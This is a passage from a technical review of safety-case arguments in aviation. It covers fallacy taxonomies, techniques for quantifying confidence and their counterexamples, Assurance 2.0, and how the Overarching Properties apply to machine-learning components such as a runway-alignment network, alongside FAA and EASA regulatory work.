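The study found fallacies in real safety cases, but its totals are a poor guide to how common they are. The team picked three of the eight cases it had found, partly because readers without expert knowledge could follow them. One repeated inference accounts for 15 of the 29 fallacies in the first row. Two careful readers can also object to different things in the same argument. The tallies imply that the two reviewers had only eight of their combined 45 fallacies in common. This was partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances, but the two also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous.

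Greenwell and colleagues then went through five general lists of fallacies. They dropped the kinds they did not expect in safety work, such as emotional appeals and deliberate deception, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight categories by the type of argument they appear in: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies. A reviewer who sees statistics in an argument can go directly to the mathematical fallacies without learning the other categories in detail.

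Arguing from ignorance is one of the unsupported assertions. An engineer does this by claiming that a hazard list is complete because there is no evidence of other hazards, without describing any search for them. The argument would be legitimate if a sufficiently exhaustive search had found nothing. Fallacious composition, which belongs under omission of key evidence, appeared in the whole-airspace case. The argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another in the next region. The vertical-separation case contained irrelevant premises. It gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

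The team planned controlled trials with students and engineers to find out whether the taxonomy helps reviewers catch more fallacies.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor who finds no fallacy still has to decide whether the argument gives enough confidence. Several groups have proposed ways to calculate that confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and a journal version followed in 2017. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a claim from the probabilities of whatever it depends on. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, which keeps support for a claim, support against it and uncertainty separate. One uses weighted averages.

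Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, to check that they had understood the technique. Then they changed the example to an extreme case, reusing the original weights and rules where they could. Nine of the twelve techniques gave an implausible result. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example did not lend itself to plausible variations.

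One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. Suppose a system has 21 hazards, and engineers have eliminated 20 of them. The formal proof for each of those 20 scores 0.80 for sufficient, 0.10 for insufficient and 0.10 for uncertain. The fault tree analysis and tests for hazard 21 together score 0.815 for sufficient. The technique averages over the hazards, so the whole argument scores (20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801 for sufficient.

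Suppose someone discovers that the engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it should. Hazard 20's score for "sufficient" falls to 0.05, and the average becomes (19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Suppose instead that all the proofs are good, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows.

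| Version | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Proof for hazard 20 void | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Records contradict the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. All three versions pass that test. Averaging is wrong here because one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft, however well engineers have dealt with the other 20.

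Other techniques fail in different ways. A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues gave 89.5 percent confidence in a system's safety when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was 85 percent. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85 percent to 0.1 percent, the result fell only to 86.4 percent. Under a technique by Nair and colleagues, two hopelessly incompetent engineers could earn very high confidence for their hazard log, because assessors answer questions about whether the engineers worked independently and whether information about their competence exists.

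The published evidence for the techniques was weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and their judgments differed from the technique's results by about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same answers both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but this only shows what they expected.

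### The reply from Assurance 2.0

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has a good reason for wanting to measure an argument's strength numerically. Rushby (2017) counted 71 objectives in DO-178C for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. If the full set makes a compelling argument, the smaller sets must make weaker ones, and regulators need some idea of how much weaker.

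Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, have developed a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) show how doubt about an argument adds to the risk of the system. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is P times the risk when it is correct, plus (1 − P) times the risk when it is not. For example, an argument might claim to meet the usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, when the true rate would be one in a million hours if the argument were wrong. With 99 percent confidence in the argument, the overall rate is about 11 failures in a billion hours, and about 10 of those 11 come from the 1 percent of doubt. This is a strong reason to care about confidence, but it also means that the result depends almost entirely on a subjective estimate.

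Assurance 2.0 assigns a probability only to an argument that has passed two checks. Reviewers first look for defeaters and either resolve them or accept the remaining doubts as negligible. They then check that each claim follows deductively from the claims below it and any stated conditions. The probability helps people compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their two earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in the supporting claims, and the other subtracted the total doubt from 100 percent. With 20 supporting claims at 95 percent confidence each, the first gives 36 percent and the second gives zero.

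In their new method, how they calculate confidence in a step depends on why it has several supporting claims. If each claim covers a separate part of the problem, they average the confidence in the claims, and the average can be weighted. If several claims address the same problem in different ways, confidence can rise.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect this method. They are right about the procedure for the void proof, because reviewers would judge the claim about hazard 20 unsupported and stop before calculating anything. But the protection comes from the reviewers' judgment, since Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. Their answer to the incomplete hazard list is better, because their method multiplies confidence in the hazards' elimination (90 percent)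 by confidence in the list. If confidence in the list is 85 percent, the result is 76.5 percent, and if it is 0.1 percent, the result is less than 0.1 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on the choice of hazards is weaker. If two supporting claims have 95 and 50 percent confidence, the average is 72.5 percent. Splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95 percent each raises the average to 90.9 percent, although nothing about the system has changed. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true when someone divides the evidence, but each part of a divided claim is at least as likely to be true as the whole, so the average still rises. Giving the ten parts together the same weight as the original claim can prevent this, but someone has to choose the weights.

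The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples show that nobody should approve a critical system based on these calculations alone, and Assurance 2.0 doesn't involve doing so. Graydon and Holloway did not claim that probability theory is wrong or that numbers are useless. Their study also doesn't show that the techniques do worse on average than unaided judgment. Showing that would take experiments or historical data. They suggested testing whether different people get similar numbers for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system score alike, and whether low confidence goes with more accidents. Assurance 2.0's numbers need the same tests. iTest does too, because its last question asks for a judgment of confidence, even though it doesn't ask for a number.

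### Automation

Checking arguments by hand is slow and takes scarce expertise. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, wanted computers to do part of the review. Other researchers have automated the writing with Clarissa, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0 that builds cases from reusable formal parts. A computer can check whether such parts fit together, but people still have to decide whether each part suits the system.

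Holloway thinks tools matter much less than getting the ideas right, and considers an ordinary text editor enough for FAN. Wasson and Holloway advise beginners to write and share small arguments by hand, since tools make it easier to produce large checklists that only look like arguments. In their 2025 paper, Daw and Holloway also say that early use of the Overarching Properties must stay manual. This seems right while so few people have written or judged an OPRA, because reusable parts would spread early mistakes from one project to the next. Keeping the work manual will be harder if applications multiply, and the library of approved patterns that Daw's drone team proposed would be a step toward the reuse that Clarissa automates.

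## Can the Overarching Properties support approval of machine learning in aircraft?

Daw and Holloway recommend the Overarching Properties for technologies where engineers have not yet agreed on what makes a product safe. Machine learning is the leading example. Engineers usually choose a neural network, which is a set of simple calculations linked by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so the engineers do not write the program's rules themselves. Published studies have applied the properties to at least six machine learning systems, five from Daw and Holloway's list of case studies and a sixth that is hypothetical.

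### Why a trained network fits DO-178C badly

DO-178C relies on tracing code back to requirements. In the fuel-warning program, a reviewer can trace the line of code that compares the sensor's reading with 40 to a requirement. A network trained on thousands of labeled readings might light the lamp at exactly the same moments, yet none of its weights would correspond to the number 40. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) treat the training data as the new low-level requirements and find that a gap remains between the requirements people write and how the network behaves.

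Coverage analysis also stops being useful for neural networks, because full coverage is no evidence that the testing was thorough. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

A neural network can also meet its requirements and still make errors. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a network recognize an object with 98 percent probability, which allows it to be wrong 2 percent of the time. Somebody has to show that those errors, and any errors on inputs that no test included, don't endanger the aircraft. Predicting how a network will perform on untested inputs is still a research problem.

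### Where robustness and generalization belong

Machine-learning researchers want a network to be robust, meaning that it keeps working when its input is slightly disturbed, and to generalize, meaning that it works on inputs that were not in its training data. Daw and Holloway warn against treating such qualities as the Overarching Properties, because the qualities are relevant but not sufficient. Instead, they divide the work of showing that a network has these qualities among the three properties.

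| Quality | Under Intent | Under Correctness | Under Innocuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Requirements state how robust the network must be. | Tests and analysis show that it is. | (not assigned) |
| Generalization | Requirements state how well it must perform on unseen inputs. | Separate test data measure this. | The argument explains how the system stays safe when an input falls outside the tested range. |

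The applicant must also justify the choice of methods, for example by explaining why a particular set of tests is enough to establish the required robustness.

The last cell in the table doesn't quite fit the wording of Innocuity, which covers parts of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require. An unfamiliar image is not part of the implementation, and the network that processes it is required. If the image shows a foreseeable condition, such as a wet runway at dusk, a wrong output looks more like a failure of Correctness. Daw and Holloway's placement is still practical, because testing can't cover every possible image and the argument has to cover the rest somewhere. But an assessor who enforces the working group's definitions, as Wasson and Holloway advise, could reasonably object.

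### A runway-alignment system

The most demanding of the six cases is the July 2026 study by Paul and colleagues, who work at GE. They used Holloway's properties and his FAN notation, but Holloway was not one of the authors. They imagined a system that steers an aircraft to the center of the runway after touchdown, perhaps because the pilots are incapacitated, and assumed that it was Level A. It works in four steps:

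1. Three cameras, on the nose and on each wing, take pictures of the runway.
2. Each camera feeds its own network through a filter, which is meant to block images unlike the training data.
3. Each network computes the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle between the aircraft and that line.
4. The flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

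The system is hypothetical and its data are simulated. The images come from a public Stanford dataset that shows a single runway from the right wing of a Cessna in a flight simulator, so no data represent the other two cameras. To keep the network simple, its creators reduced each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 gray squares. Even with only 256 shades per square, there would be about 10^308 possible pictures, compared with the fuel-warning program's 256 possible readings.

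The creators trained one network on 179,327 images from all lighting conditions and set aside 26,396 for testing. They also trained other networks, each on a single lighting condition. The table compares the all-conditions network, which Paul and colleagues chose for their study, with the one trained only on morning images.

| Test images | Error after training on all conditions | Error after training on morning images only |
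|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Night | 15.7 | 103.4 |

The two networks differ only in their training data, and at night one has more than six times the error of the other. Even the better network has four to six times as much error at night as in the other conditions. The figures combine squared errors in distance and angle, so a reader cannot convert them into meters from the center line. The study's example requirements also set no maximum error, so an assessor cannot decide whether 15.7 is acceptable.

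### The three arguments

Paul and colleagues wrote a general argument for each property, meant for any network that finishes training before it enters service. They apply the properties only to the component that contains the network and its filter. Other standards can cover the cameras, the flight management system and the autopilot.

Their argument for Intent requires the component's requirements to be correct, complete and verifiable. Because the network learns its detailed behavior from data, the argument also requires training data that suits the foreseeable operating conditions and contains no malicious or incorrect samples. The network must not operate outside the conditions the stakeholders had in mind.

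For Correctness, engineers have to show that they trained the network properly and that it meets its requirements. They check it after training and again on the aircraft's computer, or on a suitable substitute, using data that the developers have not seen. Developers who had seen the data could tune the network to pass the check without making it work better in service.

Innocuity was the hardest property to argue. With ordinary software, engineers can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement, but they often cannot divide a network into required and surplus parts. Paul and colleagues therefore looked for dangerous behavior instead. A safety assessment lists every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and a requirement must address each one. The list includes wrong outputs from a network performing as well as expected, since no network is always right.

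No requirement on the component itself can deal with such an output, because a network that misjudges a normal-looking image has no other information that would reveal the mistake. The argument therefore allows for requirements on downstream equipment, which is why the design has three cameras and a flight management system that compares their results. Whether the component has Innocuity then depends partly on other equipment. This is a sensible way to build an aircraft, but it means an assessor cannot judge the network on its own.

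Paul and colleagues conclude that no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact once requirements deal with every identified failure. This conclusion also depends on the assessment having found every failure, which they acknowledge is hard to prove for systems of this kind. The fuel-warning case depends on the same assumption about its hazard list, but engineers have far more possibilities to consider with a network that processes images.

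### Networks that err together

Under the example requirement, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Read literally, this misses the errors that matter most. There is no alarm if all three networks make the same mistake, because their results agree, or if two of them agree on a wrong value. There is also no alarm if a single network is wrong and the other two are right, which is the kind of error that led the team to add the extra cameras. A majority vote could handle that last case, but none of the listed requirements specifies one.

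Networks trained on similar images may well make the same mistakes, and these three do poorly at night. Suppose each is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000. All three would be wrong on the same landing about once in a billion landings if their errors were independent, but possibly once in 1,000 if they made the same mistakes. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has proved that redundant networks can be kept independent. They ask how engineers could make networks different enough in their training data, structure and starting weights. The same problem had come up for separately written programs in the experiments on design diversity that Holloway cited in the 1990s.

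The alarm requirement also does not define how far apart two results must be to disagree, or how long a cycle lasts. Paul and colleagues want their arguments to cover landings with no human supervision as well, but in those landings an alarm alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway.

The listed requirements for the network contain a simpler mistake. They include computing the angle between the aircraft and the center line but omit the distance from that line. An aircraft rolling parallel to the center line but ten meters to one side has an angle of zero. A network that reported only the angle would meet these requirements, but the flight management system would receive no indication that the aircraft's position needed correcting.

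The missing distance is a flaw in the example that the general argument for Intent would expose, because the requirements must be complete. Paul and colleagues also describe the triple redundancy as a simple illustration and say that their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive. The alarm is a more serious problem because the argument for Innocuity relies on it. Under the general argument, each failure needs a requirement that deals with it, but the assessor has to notice that a particular requirement doesn't work.

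### A battery monitor and an LED detector

The same GE group had earlier tried its arguments on a network that monitors the health of a battery in a flight recorder's backup power supply, a Level D system whose failure would have minor consequences. Daw and Holloway attribute the gaps in the group's arguments for Intent and Correctness to doubts about whether the data represented real conditions. The group did establish Innocuity, which had caused the most trouble in the runway case, probably because Innocuity concerns only unacceptable impacts and a wrong reading from this monitor has few ways of causing one. Success on Innocuity at Level D is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work at Level A.

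Luettig and colleagues studied a prototype called ADIMA, which uses electrical behavior to recognize the devices plugged into an aircraft's computers. They considered it for cabin lighting at Level D and emergency lighting at Level A. The network that identifies the color of an LED made no mistakes on the training and validation data. But it misidentified every motor and empty socket they tested as an LED, usually with nearly complete confidence.

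They therefore added a second network that compresses each measurement and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error means the device is unlike those in the training data. This worked well for motors and empty sockets. In a later test, however, the second network failed to flag an unfamiliar type of green LED, which behaved electrically like a blue one. The runway system's input filter could fail in the same way, since such a filter can detect only that an input is unusual.

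Writing the argument for ADIMA revealed several defeaters. The team did not know whether it had listed all the relevant operating conditions, how much test data would be enough, or whether it had found every source of unintended behavior. This is the best evidence so far that the properties are useful for machine learning, because writing the argument turned a general unease about neural networks into specific questions that an applicant and a regulator can discuss, although it did not answer them.

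### Three applications compared

Daw and Holloway also took part in a comparison of three publicly available applications. Späth, Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, wrote an argument for each:

- A runway landing guidance system uses camera images. Its argument concentrates on the quality of the training data, measures of performance, and detection of unfamiliar inputs.
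- A collision-avoidance network imitates a table of decisions that engineers have already validated. Its argument combines mathematical proof with safeguards that operate during flight.
- An engine monitor combines machine learning with physical models of the engine. Its argument links evidence about the model's behavior to the safety goals of the wider system.

The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology and its use. The collision-avoidance network's output can be compared with correct answers in a table, whereas no such table exists for every possible view of a runway that the camera system might encounter. This suggests that early approvals will be easier for networks that replace a known calculation than for networks that interpret images.

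Späth and colleagues see another benefit for regulators, who could compare the arguments of different applicants and learn which methods work best. This would work only if applicants submitted enough arguments for similar products and regulators had people who could judge them.

### What regulators are doing

The FAA and EASA both accept that existing methods do not fully cover machine learning, but they have responded differently. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favors using existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate and starting with low-risk applications. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA intends to approve learned systems first. All three GE arguments assume a fixed network, so they fit this plan.

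The FAA settles new questions case by case through documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe an approved issue paper for a Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is Level D and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The issue paper records an agreed means of compliance, but their account of it does not mention the Overarching Properties. An applicant could still use the same process to propose an argument based on the properties.

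The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about certain characteristics of a trained network, including the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Applicants would write requirements for these characteristics, then show that the deployed system meets them. This is close to Daw and Holloway's division between Intent and Correctness, though the FAA presents it separately.

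EASA is writing general guidance first, centered on "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on development to the data and the training. EASA (2026) reported in a paper for a September 2026 conference that it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 it released a third version of its technical guidance for comment, adding advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

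Luettig and colleagues tried an earlier version of EASA's guidance on ADIMA and found the work similar to following DO-178C. Many objectives did not apply because they concerned how pilots interact with AI, which pilots do not do with ADIMA. The number of objectives also changed little between Level A and Level D. The Overarching Properties let the team choose evidence that suited the system, but an authority would first have to agree to it.

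Industry and regulators are also drafting a joint standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It covers the data, training and installation of networks that learn from labeled examples before entering service. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard focuses on the development process rather than the deployed product, and EASA worries about the schedule.

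The first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Applicants may therefore soon have a published standard as an alternative to the Overarching Properties for a system like the battery monitor. They won't have one for a system like the runway system, so an argument based on the properties would be one of their few options. In Europe, that option would be unavailable at first, because EASA will initially refuse applications that put machine learning in Level A or B components.
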